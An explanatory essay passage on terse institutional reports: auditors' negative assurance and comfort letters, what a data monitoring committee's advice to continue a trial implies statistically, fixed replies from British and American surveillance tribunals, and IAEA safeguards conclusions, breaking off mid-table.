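Accountants also give negative assurance in private, to the banks that sell a company's new shares or bonds. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue these banks, called underwriters, if the offering documents contain a material falsehood. An underwriter can defend itself by showing that it carried out a reasonable investigation, and a comfort letter from the company's auditor is part of its evidence.

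The PCAOB's *AS 6101* limits who may receive a comfort letter. Named underwriters qualify, as do other parties whose lawyers confirm in writing that they have the same legal defense. For an unregistered offering, a bank must sign a representation letter stating that its investigation is substantially like the one it would do for a registered offering. An ordinary investor can't get a comfort letter. The accountant addresses it to people who have promised to do their own checking, so they have less excuse for treating it as a guarantee.

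The letter can cover matters such as unaudited quarterly figures and changes in debt or share capital since the last accounts. The accountant may give negative assurance on the quarterly figures only if it has reviewed them under AS 4105. Otherwise, it has to list the procedures it carried out and what it found, and leave the underwriter to draw the conclusion, because "nothing came to our attention" would suggest a search broad enough to have found something.

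Negative assurance about changes since the last accounts also has a time limit. The accountant may give it only up to a date less than 135 days after the end of the last period it audited or reviewed. If that period ended on March 31, the last possible date is August 12. From August 13, the accountant can report only procedures and findings, such as that the July ledger showed $40 million of debt. Even if it asks the same questions as it would have the day before, its knowledge of the company is too old to support a general statement.

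The 135-day limit can delay an offering or force the underwriters to accept a weaker letter. PLI, which trains American lawyers, lists "Mind the 135-day rule" and "Have a back-up plan" among its tips.

Accountants normally describe the procedures they performed in the comfort letter. But if they give negative assurance on quarterly figures, they needn't list the steps of the AS 4105 review. Underwriters and their lawyers can look those steps up, so the negative-assurance wording works as shorthand for them.

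### Whether readers can tell the levels apart

Ordinary readers don't know the procedures, and experiments suggest that many can't judge what limited assurance is worth.

*Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* describes an experiment in which each participant received either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. Some reports included "contrasting statements", which compared the amount of evidence and the level of assurance with those of the other kind of report. Participants couldn't distinguish the two levels without these statements, which improved their understanding.

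The investors in *Managing Expectations* (2025) were better at telling the two levels of assurance apart. MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, judged sustainability information that came with either limited or reasonable assurance, and experienced auditors provided a comparison. The students had less confidence in information with limited assurance but, compared with the auditors, didn't lower their confidence enough. They could tell the levels apart whether the company had written its report for investors or for a broader audience.

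Auditors are an imperfect benchmark. They know better than anyone what a review leaves out, but they also have an interest in the public not expecting too much of them.

*The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* reports a stranger result. Nonprofessional investors saw a company's financial and sustainability results along with assurance reports. When the sustainability assurance came in a separate report, they judged the company a better investment if that assurance was limited rather than reasonable. When a single report covered assurance on both sustainability and the accounts, the level of sustainability assurance made no difference to their judgments.

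The vocabulary may be partly to blame, because in everyday English "nothing has come to our attention" sounds more reassuring than "reasonable".

Other experiments found that the level of assurance mattered little. In one with 153 non-experts, people who read an environmental report without assurance found bad news more believable than good news. Either level of assurance removed this difference. In another, assurance made environmental and social information seem more reliable, but the level had no significant effect on its own. Readers trusted reasonable assurance more when it came from a leading accounting firm than from a specialist consultant, but the type of provider made no difference with limited assurance.

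These experiments used hypothetical companies and mostly amateur readers, so they don't show how a bank's credit analyst would react. They suggest that many people notice whether an accountant has signed something and pay much less attention to how hard the accountant looked. If so, those people will overestimate how often the work behind a limited assurance report detects misstatements.

### The complaint about the negative form, and the reply

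Critics of the negative form can point to these results. Readers learn from the sentence only that the accountant has nothing bad to report, and the limits on the search appear elsewhere in the report. In *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance*, Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003) identified three other forms in use around the world: an opinion on the procedures alone, a positive conclusion, and a positive conclusion with a paragraph on its limitations.

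During the ISAE 3000 revision, some respondents asked the IAASB to label the levels "positive assurance" and "negative assurance". The IAASB refused because such labels tended to make limited assurance sound weaker than it is. It worried that readers would trust the report too little, whereas most of the experiments suggest that they trust it too much.

Respondents also suggested describing the levels as "high" and "moderate". The board replied that neither it nor accountants could put precise levels on assurance, since the work covers such varied subjects. It set only a minimum for limited assurance, which must raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". This is honest, but it allows a very wide range of assurance. Since the board can't say how likely a review is to find an error, a reader of the report is unlikely to be able to work it out.

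The board's main remedy is to require that an ISAE 3000 report on limited assurance summarize the work and state that it gives substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance engagement would have. The experiment on contrasting statements supports this approach. But the summary has to be more detailed than in a reasonable assurance report, so an accountant who did less work may describe more of it. Some respondents warned that this could make limited assurance look like the higher level. The board thought the explicit comparison would reduce that risk.

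The 2026 draft of ISRE 2410 shows the same tension. The IAASB left out a section on "key audit matters", the hardest issues an auditor dealt with, partly because readers might think they were getting more assurance than they were. Yet it added a statement on whether anything has come to the auditor's attention that casts serious doubt on the company's survival. The board acknowledged that this statement could widen the gap between what readers expect and what auditors do, but included it because investors want an update on such a basic question. It also required the auditor to add that the statement is not a guarantee.

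### Limited assurance on sustainability reports

Negative assurance is spreading from company accounts to sustainability figures, such as those on carbon emissions and working conditions. The IAASB's new standard for this work, ISSA 5000, applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so most companies will first use it for their 2027 reports. Accountants may then no longer use ISAE 3000 for sustainability work, with one exception (IAASB, 2025). The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirms that the two levels of assurance mean the same for sustainability work as for company accounts.

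For limited assurance, the first draft of ISSA 5000 required accountants only to identify the disclosures where material errors were likely. Most respondents wanted an explicit risk assessment, and the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Basis for Conclusions* explains that the board agreed. Under the final standard, an accountant giving limited assurance assesses the risk of error in a disclosure as a whole, such as a company's total emissions. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must break the disclosure into separate claims, for instance that the total includes every factory and that each measurement is accurate.

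The board thought that managers were especially able to override the controls on sustainability figures, because those controls are less mature than the ones on accounts. But it required accountants to address this risk only for reasonable assurance, since doing so would take a deeper understanding of the controls than limited assurance involves. A clean limited assurance report therefore provides less protection against deliberate misstatement by executives than against their mistakes.

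The board also hoped its approach would ease a later move from limited to reasonable assurance. The European Union has since dropped its plan for that move. Its revised sustainability directive, which Deloitte reports came into force on March 19, 2026, keeps limited assurance mandatory. EY's *CSRD simplified* (2026) notes that the directive also removes the European Commission's power to adopt standards for reasonable assurance. According to Speeki, which sells compliance services, the directive now covers EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, for financial years from 2027.

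The Commission must adopt a limited assurance standard by July 1, 2027, halfway through the first year the standard is likely to cover (Accountancy Europe, 2026). Accountancy Europe, which represents the profession, wants ISSA 5000 to be the baseline, but the Commission could choose something different. Australia has gone further than the EU. Its standard-setter, AUASB, adopted a version of ISSA 5000 in January 2025 and is phasing in both limited and reasonable assurance for climate reports.

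### What gives the formula its content

Prescribed procedures give "nothing has come to our attention" a minimum meaning and make it possible to show that an accountant used the sentence improperly. ISRE 2400 requires records detailed enough for an experienced accountant with no connection to the job to understand what the reviewer did, what it found and how it reached its main judgments. Inspectors can see these records, which are not public.

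Licensing gives accountants something to lose. The *Financial Reporting Manual* of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, explains that the SEC won't recognize a certified public accountant who isn't licensed and in good standing. If the PCAOB revokes a firm's registration, the firm can lose all its listed clients at once, and any listed company that changes auditor as a result has to disclose the revocation publicly.

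The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose which engagements to examine and can read the confidential files. This partly solves the problem of a secret that nobody can check, because investors know that someone independent of both the auditor and the client might see the evidence, even though they don't see it themselves. However, inspectors examine only a sample of engagements and concentrate on full audits.

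Liability is the weakest support for negative assurance. Under Section 11, investors can sue an auditor over its audit report in an offering document, but an SEC rule exempts its review reports on interim figures. In Britain, courts have been reluctant to let investors at large sue auditors even over full audits, and PwC also disclaimed responsibility to them for its HSBC review. An auditor that signs a careless review probably has more to fear from its regulator than from the people who relied on the review.

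## Data monitoring committees' advice to continue unchanged

A data monitoring committee (DMC) can report in fewer words than an auditor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drug trials, accepts this as a complete report in its *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006): "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace that guidance, keeps the sentence but changes "study" to "trial". According to both documents, committees give this advice more often than any other. FDA still listed the newer text as a draft in July 2026, so the 2006 guidance remains in effect.

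Most large trials now seem to have a data monitoring committee. In a review of 294 trials published in leading medical journals in 2014, about 81% probably had one (cited in Eckstein, 2019, *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data*).

### From the unblinded report to one sentence

Before the trial starts, the committee agrees on a charter with the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. The charter covers when the committee will meet, who may see the interim results and how the committee will decide whether to advise stopping early. The members are mostly doctors in the relevant field, with at least one statistician. They shouldn't work on the trial or have a financial stake in it.

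For each meeting, a statistician prepares a report in two parts. The sponsor's staff can join the session on the open part, which covers matters such as enrollment and dropouts. Only the committee and the statistician attend the session on the closed part, which compares the treatment groups. Afterwards the committee gives the sponsor its recommendation.

The FDA recommends that data monitoring committee members know which group received the drug, rather than seeing only "Group A" and "Group B". A committee may want to stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would require to stop for benefit, and it can't do that without knowing which group is which.

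The sponsor makes the final decision on whether a trial continues. Fierce Biotech's *Praxis flouts phase 3 futility finding, forging ahead with tremor trial* reports that a committee advised the biotechnology company Praxis to stop a trial that was unlikely to succeed, and that Praxis continued it anyway, partly because enrollment was well advanced. Anyone who hears that a trial is continuing should therefore check whether the committee recommended continuing.

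The committee says so little because the sponsor, like the doctors who enroll patients, shouldn't learn how the treatments compare. If a sponsor that knows the interim results changes the design, people will suspect it of trying to rescue a failing drug or lock in a lucky result. Eckstein describes the Light Study, a trial of the obesity drug Contrave's effects on the heart. A small team at the company received confidential access to interim data so that the company could apply for approval, and the results then leaked to more than 100 people. The interim results made Contrave look like one of the most effective heart drugs ever, but the benefit had disappeared by the time half of the expected heart attacks and other outcomes had occurred. The FDA required a new trial because the leak had compromised the old one.

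Some trials let their leaders learn only whether the data monitoring committee recommends continuing. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the protocol for a trial of stopping antibiotics, sets this rule. If a committee wants a change, FDA advises it to release the minimum data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision.

The secrecy is usually temporary. Committees keep the minutes of their closed sessions confidential until the trial ends, when the FDA may request them and the data behind each interim analysis. Careless advice therefore has a fair chance of being discovered, which is rare among bodies bound to secrecy.

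### What "continue" tells an outsider

Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, where "working" means having the effect its trial was designed to detect. The trial has 90% power, so it would detect a working drug nine times in ten. The committee looks at the results once, when half the data are in.

Statisticians summarize the results as Z, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. A trial with no interim look normally succeeds if Z is above 1.96 at the end. An extra look gives a useless drug a second chance to succeed by luck, so the thresholds have to be higher. The popular O'Brien-Fleming boundary makes early success very difficult. With one interim look, its threshold is about 1.98/√t, where t is the share of the data collected. That gives 2.80 at the halfway point and 1.98 at the end.

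If the committee can stop the trial only for clear benefit, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For 90% power, a working drug must have an average Z of about 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 at the end of the trial, because 90% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its average.
2. Z grows with the square root of the amount of data, so its average halfway through is 3.24 × √0.5, or about 2.29.
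3. The boundary of 2.80 is about 0.51 above that average. A working drug therefore falls short of it 69% of the time.
4. A useless drug has an average Z of zero and falls short 99.7% of the time.
5. Out of 1,000 such trials, 500 test working drugs and 347 of those continue. The other 500 test useless drugs and 499 of those continue. The chance that a drug works after "continue" is 347 in 846, or 41%.

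(The slightly higher final threshold means that the trial needs a little under 1% more patients, which hardly affects these figures.)

So "continue" is mildly bad news here. The drug could have won early, and it didn't.

Many trials can also stop for futility, which Ellenberg and Shaw, in *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, define as having little or no chance of demonstrating the hoped-for effect. Suppose the committee stops the trial if Z is below 0.5. This removes 346 of the 499 useless drugs and 18 of the 347 working ones, though about two-thirds of those 18 would have failed at the end anyway. That leaves 329 working drugs and 153 useless ones, so after "continue" a drug has a 329 in 482 chance of working, or 68%.

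The committee uses the same words in both cases, but they lower the chance in one and raise it in the other. The result depends on what else the committee could have advised:

| Possible reasons for stopping at this look | Chance that the drug works after "continue" |
|---|---|
| Clear benefit | 41% |
| Safety problems unrelated to whether the drug works | 50% |
| Clear benefit or futility | 68% |
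| Futility | 76% |

The committee knows the value of Z. The chance that the drug works is only about 19% if Z is just above 0.5, and about 98% if it is just below 2.80. Outsiders hear "continue" in both cases, so they can only estimate the chance at 68%.

*Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors*, a report on the ROME cancer trial, shows how wide a range of interim results can lead to the same advice. The committee would have considered stopping if the trial's conditional power had fallen to 5%. Conditional power is the chance of final success, given the results so far and an assumption about the rest. It was 88.7%, and the committee recommended enrolling patients as planned, though it could have given the same advice at 6%.

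A vaccine trial for pancreatic cancer resembled the first case in the table. According to Eckstein, the sponsor, NewLink Genetics, planned reviews after 222, 333 and 444 deaths, at which the committee could stop the trial if the vaccine group was surviving longer by a wide enough margin and would otherwise let it continue. The committee twice recommended continuing, and the company called the first recommendation an "anticipated outcome". With NewLink's thresholds, 90% power and an even chance beforehand that the vaccine worked, that chance would have fallen to about 42% after the first "continue" and 24% after the second. In the final results, patients in the vaccine group lived three months less than those in the control group, and investors sued.

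### Whether a committee must stop at a boundary

These calculations assume that committees follow their stopping rules. FDA's 2006 guidance says that a committee will usually recommend stopping once results cross a boundary for benefit but is "not obligated" to do so. Other evidence, such as an emerging safety concern, may make the balance of benefits and risks unclear.

In *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines*, Wittes (2022) described a 2001 heart trial whose monitoring board she had served on. The results had crossed the boundary for benefit by the second of two interim looks, but the board recommended continuing to the planned end because it wanted to know whether major bleeding might offset the benefit.

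A committee has much less freedom to stop early for benefit when the results have not crossed the boundary. Doing so gives a useless drug an extra chance to look successful, which raises the trial's rate of false positives above the planned rate. Continuing after the results cross the boundary for benefit doesn't raise that rate. Nor does continuing after they meet a futility rule, if the trial's statisticians set the final threshold without assuming the committee would follow that rule.

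Opinions differ on how often committees should depart from stopping guidelines. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, argued that everyone involved should accept the guidelines, and that a committee should depart from them only when unexpected findings complicate the balance of benefits and risks. Lantos and Feudtner, whom Eckstein quotes, emphasize judgment. They argue that if there were an objective way to decide, a statistician could apply the rule and nobody would need a committee.

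In a leukemia trial comparing five courses of chemotherapy with four, interim results showed a large survival benefit from the fifth. The data monitoring committee thought the effect was too big to be medically plausible and noticed that relapses hadn't fallen to match. It let the trial continue, and by the end the difference in survival had disappeared.

The patients in the worse group bear the harm from a committee's discretion. A trial of tamoxifen for preventing breast cancer had enrolled almost 14,000 women by 1997. Its committee first saw results on effectiveness in March 1995, when there had been 70 cancers among the women on placebo and 36 among those on tamoxifen. A useless drug would produce such a lopsided split in only about one in 700 trials, but the difference wasn't large enough to cross the boundary. By March 1997, the drug had roughly halved the rate of invasive cancer, a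 result that a useless drug would produce in about one in 90,000 trials. The committee voted to continue so that it could learn more about long-term side effects, and the trial ran for another year.

Tamoxifen was already on sale for treating breast cancer, so women on placebo could have asked their doctors for it if they had known what the committee knew. Eckstein notes that many consent forms promise participants any important new information that might affect their willingness to stay in a trial. The doctors running a trial can honestly tell participants that they have nothing new to report, because the committee hasn't told them anything.

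The committee waited because healthy women might take tamoxifen for years, so its side effects mattered more than they would in cancer patients. But during that last year, outsiders were wrong if they took "continue" to mean that the trial had not yet shown that the drug worked.

If committees can choose whether to follow the futility rule, outsiders may learn almost nothing from advice to continue. Suppose that committees in the example with both stopping rules ignore the futility rule half the time. Trials of about 338 working drugs and 326 useless ones then continue. The chance that a drug still in trials works is 51%, practically the same as before the meeting, whereas it is 68% when committees always follow the rule.

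Some charters barely specify a stopping boundary. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, the protocol for a stroke trial, the committee speaks up only if it finds "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that a treatment is clearly good or bad for some or all patients, along with evidence likely to change future treatment. The protocol says this standard can't be defined precisely, but that a difference of at least three standard errors in a major outcome may be needed. With a bar this high, the committee can look at the data as often as it likes without much risk of a false positive. But outsiders learn very little from its silence, because the data could still show a fairly strong trend in either direction.

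### Safety signals still under watch

A committee may advise "continue" even when it has seen signs of harm, as RECOVERY's oseltamivir comparison showed. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group at the halfway point, and 20 on the drug have had a stroke, compared with 10 on placebo. The drug might have doubled the risk, but the standard error of the difference is about √(20 + 10), or 5.5 strokes, so Z is only 1.8 and chance could easily explain the gap.

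The committee also compares many kinds of side effect. If it checks 20 unrelated ones and the drug causes none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly between the groups at the usual 5% level. A committee that stopped for every such difference would end most trials of harmless drugs. The committee could reasonably recommend continuing, ask for more detail on the strokes and schedule an extra meeting, and the public would hear the same sentence as if there had been no strokes.

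The FDA advises committees to require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. It makes an exception when the drug also seems to be helping, since the committee may need a precise estimate of the harm to weigh against the benefit. A trial with a worrying safety signal can therefore continue for longer if the drug looks promising. Committees can also recommend something short of stopping, such as a lower dose, new screening tests or a warning to participants. A recommendation to "continue without modifications" at least suggests that the committee hasn't found a risk it thinks it can reduce in one of these ways.

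The committee may also be answering a narrower question than the one listeners care about. In the Heart Protection Study, the stopping rule concerned deaths from any cause. According to Eckstein, by the second year the groups clearly differed in heart attacks, strokes and operations to restore blood flow, which the treatment had cut by 30%. Migrino and Topol argued that the stopping rule should have included these outcomes. Stopping then would have left the question about deaths unanswered, but many patients would surely have wanted to know that the treatment could reduce their risk of a heart attack.

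### How the advice can leak more than it should

An adaptive design allows a trial to change in planned ways as results come in. For example, the committee might recommend enlarging the trial or dropping one of several doses. The committee therefore has more possible messages than "stop" and "continue", and each of them reveals something about the results.

A change in sample size can reveal the interim result almost exactly. Suppose a trial was planned for 1,000 patients and had 90% power. Its public protocol says that after 500 patients, the committee will choose a new total that gives the trial a 90% chance of success if the trend so far continues. If the final test uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96, the interim result that leads to a total of N patients is

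Z = √500 × (1.96√N + 1.28√(N − 500)) / N.

If the company then announces a new target of 1,500 patients, anyone can use the formula to find that Z was about 1.74, roughly three-quarters of the 2.29 the company hoped for. A target of 2,000 would mean a Z of 1.53, or two-thirds of what it hoped for. For a drug that started with even odds of working, a Z of 1.74 raises the chance that it works to about 79%. Investors and doctors then know almost as much about the drug's effectiveness as the committee's members do, even though the committee hasn't disclosed any patient data.

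*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a set of reporting guidelines, warns that even speculation about interim results may influence how doctors treat patients, assess outcomes and report harms.

The simplest safeguard is to offer fewer choices. If the total can only be 1,000 or 1,500, a switch to 1,500 reveals only a range of possible results. The sponsor can also keep the exact formula out of the public protocol by putting it in a confidential document for the committee. A speaker at FDA (2001), a public meeting on these committees, recommended that sponsors work out the minimum they need to know. A sponsor that only needs to know whether its chance of success is above 60% should ask for a yes or no instead of the data.

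A trial can avoid the problem by basing its new size on blinded data, such as the total number of heart attacks across both groups. Under FDA's 2024 draft, the sponsor can make such changes itself, as long as it hasn't seen the comparison between groups. If the change depends on that comparison, a separate adaptation committee can handle it. Citeline's *Data Monitoring Committees Can Support Certain Adaptive Design Trials, US FDA Says* reports that, in the draft, FDA favors leaving this work to the monitoring committee only when the design is fairly simple.

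Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that under FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, a committee's recommendation may deviate from the planned algorithm. This makes it harder to infer the data from the advice, but it also makes the trial's false positive rate harder to calculate.

Readers often can't tell which of these precautions a trial took. The ACE statement cites two reviews of published adaptive trials, in which 52 of 68 trials and 151 of 251 trials didn't disclose how they had limited this kind of bias. In *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, only about half of the 207 people who answered the question had worked on a trial whose committee charter specified which interim information could be shared. Little hard evidence exists on what committees should share. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw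 and Thabane, 2017) reviewed 162 publications on the question and found that about 80% were based on their authors' own views and only six were surveys.

A committee can even reveal its concerns by asking for data. Some sponsors routinely provide only safety data and add data on the drug's benefits if the committee asks. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* points out that the sponsor then learns from a request that the committee is worried about safety. Including the benefit data in every report avoids this.

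### Press releases and share prices

Companies often present a recommendation to continue as good news. In June 2024, the data monitoring committee for REGAL, SELLAS Life Sciences' trial of a cancer vaccine, recommended continuing without modifications. A headline carried by Benzinga (2024) added that "No Safety or Futility Concerns Were Raised". That may be accurate, but the same announcement said that the planned interim analysis was still some months away, so the committee's review probably did not include a formal futility test like the one in the example.

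After another review of the same trial, the company's chief executive called the advice to continue "outstanding news" in Onco This Week's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee Recommends Galinpepimut-S REGAL Trial to Continue as Planned*. He also said he was encouraged that patients were living longer than expected. The survival data were blinded and combined the two groups, so the improvement might have come from the vaccine, or from everyone in the trial being healthier or better cared for than the planners had assumed.

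Other companies disclose more. Odonate Therapeutics stated in the headline of *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC) Recommends CONTESSA Continue with No Modifications* that the advice followed a planned futility analysis of a breast cancer drug. Readers can infer that the drug had passed a test, but they would need the threshold to know how hard the test was. Clive Meanwell, the chief executive of The Medicines Company, told BioWorld that the technical explanation for continuing a trial of his company's drug MDCO-216 was "not achieving a pre-specified boundary condition for stopping the trial early".

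How investors should respond to advice to continue depends on the committee's stopping rules. Suppose a company will be worth $1 billion if its only drug works and nothing if it doesn't. With even odds, it is worth $500 million before the committee meets. The same announcement that the trial will continue should lower that value by 18%, to about $410 million, if the committee could stop only for benefit, and raise it by 36%, to about $680 million, if it could also stop for futility.

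No published study seems to have measured how share prices respond to this advice. Researchers have studied the response to trial results, which are much more informative. Singh, Rocafort and colleagues (2022), in *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes*, analyzed result announcements for 13,807 trials. Hwang (2013), in *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds*, looked at announcements about 24 drugs from large companies and found that the median share price, adjusted for the wider market, rose by 0.8% on the day of good news and fell by 2.0% on the day of bad news. If results move large companies' share prices this little, advice to continue can hardly matter to them, though it could matter a lot to a company with a single drug.

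Investors seem to punish companies that change a trial partway through. In *Stock Watch*, the analyst Andy Smith describes how shares in the biotechnology company Aeglea fell 66% in a day after a new chief executive reviewed interim data. Smith thinks that unplanned early reviews are often a bad sign for a drug. Companies therefore have an incentive to publicize "no modifications", but this one case can't show whether investors reward them for it.

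A company could make its announcement far more useful, without revealing any results, by stating whether the committee could have stopped the trial for benefit, futility or safety at that meeting, what the thresholds were, and whether the committee was free to ignore them.

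## Fixed replies from surveillance tribunals and nuclear inspectors

Regulators can eventually read what a trial committee saw, but a surveillance tribunal may have to keep its evidence secret permanently. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which confirmed Apple's notice, also hears complaints from people who think an intelligence agency has spied on them unlawfully. If it gave everyone a full answer, a suspect could find out whether MI5 was monitoring them by filing a complaint. The tribunal therefore gives a fixed reply, and a newer American court gives one that reveals even less.

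Nuclear inspectors also have secrets to protect, but their employer, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), publishes graded conclusions every year because it exists partly to reassure countries about one another.

### "No determination" in Britain

The tribunal can reject a complaint at the outset if it is late, frivolous or outside its powers, and it tells the complainant so. Otherwise it asks the agencies for their records, which they must supply, and usually decides the case without showing them to the complainant.

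By law, once the Investigatory Powers Tribunal has decided a complaint, its notice to the complainant can state only that it has made a determination in the complainant's favor or that "no determination has been made in his favour". The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2015) quoted both statements in its judgment on a case brought by the Libyan dissident Abdel Hakim Belhadj and eight others.

Under the UK government's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal Rules 2018*, people who win their case receive the determination and any findings of fact. Those who lose receive a summary only if the tribunal thinks justice requires one.

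The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes* explains that "no determination" can mean either that no agency did anything to the complainant that falls within the tribunal's powers, or that an agency did something lawful. It doesn't mention a third possibility, that an agency broke the law and the tribunal missed it.

In the Belhadj case, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Determination* found in favor of one claimant, Sami Al Saadi. The other eight couldn't tell from the tribunal's reply whether British intelligence agencies had ever read their messages.

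A reply of "no determination" is good evidence that a complainant was not under unlawful surveillance, but almost no evidence about whether they were under surveillance at all. Suppose 1,000 people complain, of whom the agencies watched 90 lawfully and 10 unlawfully. If the tribunal identifies eight of the ten unlawful cases, the other 992 people receive "no determination". Two of them, or 0.2%, were under unlawful surveillance, compared with 1% of the original thousand. But 92 of them, or 9.3%, were under some kind of surveillance, compared with 10% of the original thousand.

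This depends on the tribunal having only two statements to choose from. In a case that Mr Justice Burton heard and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal published, a lawyer argued that this "binary" choice left no room for a "third way" to avoid disclosing an unlawful act. If the tribunal could find a breach and still send the "no determination" reply, the reply would be worth much less.

A fixed reply can also be wrong. In June 2015 the tribunal made no determination in favor of British human rights groups, but found that the eavesdropping agency GCHQ had mishandled the data of two foreign ones, according to The Register's *GCHQ didn't illegally spy on Brit NGOs, tribunal rules* (2015). In early July, the tribunal admitted that one of the victims was Amnesty International, not the Egyptian group it had named. Amnesty had held a false all-clear for more than a week and could not have discovered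 the mistake by itself.

The tribunal can get the law wrong too. In March 2016, it sent Privacy International the "no determination" reply in a case about hacking by GCHQ. The law seemed to bar other courts from reviewing the tribunal's decisions, but in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the High Court could do so. In January 2021, the High Court held that the tribunal had been too permissive about one kind of general warrant (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2022). The tribunal issued its 2022 judgment in open and closed versions, and its counsel discussed with the government side which closed passages could go into the open version.

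### One American notice for every outcome

The US Data Protection Review Court handles complaints from Europeans who think American intelligence agencies have misused their data. The person's national data regulator sends the complaint to a civil liberties officer in the US intelligence community, who investigates. The complainant can then ask for three of the court's judges to review the case. A special advocate argues the complainant's side, but can't tell the complainant anything secret.

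The US Department of Justice's *Data Protection Review Court* (2022), the rule that created the court, sets out the standard notice that every complainant receives at the end of a review. The notice states that the review is complete and that the court either "did not identify any covered violations" or ordered any appropriate remedy.

| What happened | British reply | American reply |
|---|---|---|
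| No surveillance | No determination | Standard notice |
| Lawful surveillance | No determination | Standard notice |
| Unlawful surveillance that the judges missed | No determination | Standard notice |
| Unlawful surveillance that the judges found | Determination in the complainant's favor | Standard notice |

If the American court handled the same 1,000 complaints, everyone would receive the same notice, and each person would still have a 1% chance of having been a victim. A good court would have corrected eight of the ten violations, leaving only two people with a problem. But the court has no freedom to speak, in the terms of the earlier formula. Its notice would be the same whether it had found all ten violations or none, so complainants would have to take the corrections on trust.

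The British reply reveals some surveillance, since every complainant who wins learns that an agency was watching. The American notices avoid even that, but they have a serious drawback, because nobody outside the government can learn from them whether the court has ever ruled against an agency. Publishing the yearly number of violations could help, at least once there are enough complaints that the total wouldn't point to anyone in particular.

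The secrecy may not last forever. At least every five years, the US Commerce Department must ask the agencies whether they have declassified anything about a complaint and, if so, tell the complainant.

### Whether such a reply is a remedy

EU law gives people a right to an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. Critics object that complainants don't have an effective remedy if they never find out whether they won. Complainants can't correct a mistake in evidence they haven't seen, decide whether an appeal is worthwhile, or claim compensation for a violation nobody has confirmed.

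Governments answer that fuller replies would undermine their policy of neither confirming nor denying surveillance. They add that the judges see the secret files and can order the agencies to act, so a violation can end even if the victim never learns of it.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted most of this in *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010). Malcolm Kennedy suspected that the police were tapping his phone and had received the "no determination" reply. The court found that reply sufficient because anything more would defeat the policy. It also noted that successful complainants were entitled to findings of fact. The American notice carries no such entitlement, so the ruling supports it less well than it supports the British reply.

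The EU's courts have addressed the question in cases about data transfers to the United States. European companies can send personal data there freely only if American protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down two earlier arrangements for failing this test. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* explains that the United States responded with stronger privacy rules and the new review court, and the European Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023.

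The French politician Philippe Latombe asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's decision approving the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and lost on September 3, 2025. According to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025), he argued that the US Data Protection Review Court was not independent of the executive, and the General Court pointed to several safeguards. Under the Justice Department's rule, the Attorney General doesn't supervise the review court's judges from day to day, the judges are protected against removal, and their decisions bind the intelligence agencies.

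The judgment is a weak guide to whether the identical notices are acceptable, because Latombe mainly complained about who the judges answer to, not what they may tell people. In *EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the two successful challenges, called Latombe's case "rather narrow". It also argued that the ruling on the review court does not match the facts in the United States.

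The ruling may also be out of date. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the General Court assessed American law as it stood when the Commission approved the arrangement, under the previous administration, although the Court of Justice had earlier considered the situation at the time of the appeal. The choice of date matters a great deal because the American court rests on a president's order and an Attorney General's rule, both of which a later administration could change.

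Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31, 2025, according to the notice *Case C-703/25 P* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). That court has been harder to satisfy. The Commission could also suspend the arrangement.

### How nuclear inspectors grade countries

The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work. A country that opens a uranium plant to inspectors doesn't want the plant's layout to reach its competitors or enemies. The agency can protect this information and still publish a conclusion about the country.

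What it can conclude depends mainly on two agreements:

- Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material, sends in accounts and plant designs, and lets inspectors check them at the declared sites. This allows the agency to conclude that *declared* material remained in peaceful use.
- An additional protocol gives the agency more information and access to more places, including ones where the country has declared no nuclear material. With this, it may eventually reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

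The broader conclusion is much harder to reach, because a country could account for all the nuclear material at its declared plants and still run a secret plant elsewhere. The agency must find no sign that declared material has gone missing and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2024, making more than 3,000 checks on the ground. It sorted the countries like this:

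| Conclusion for 2024 | Countries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 | Both agreements, evaluation complete |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 | Both agreements, evaluation unfinished |
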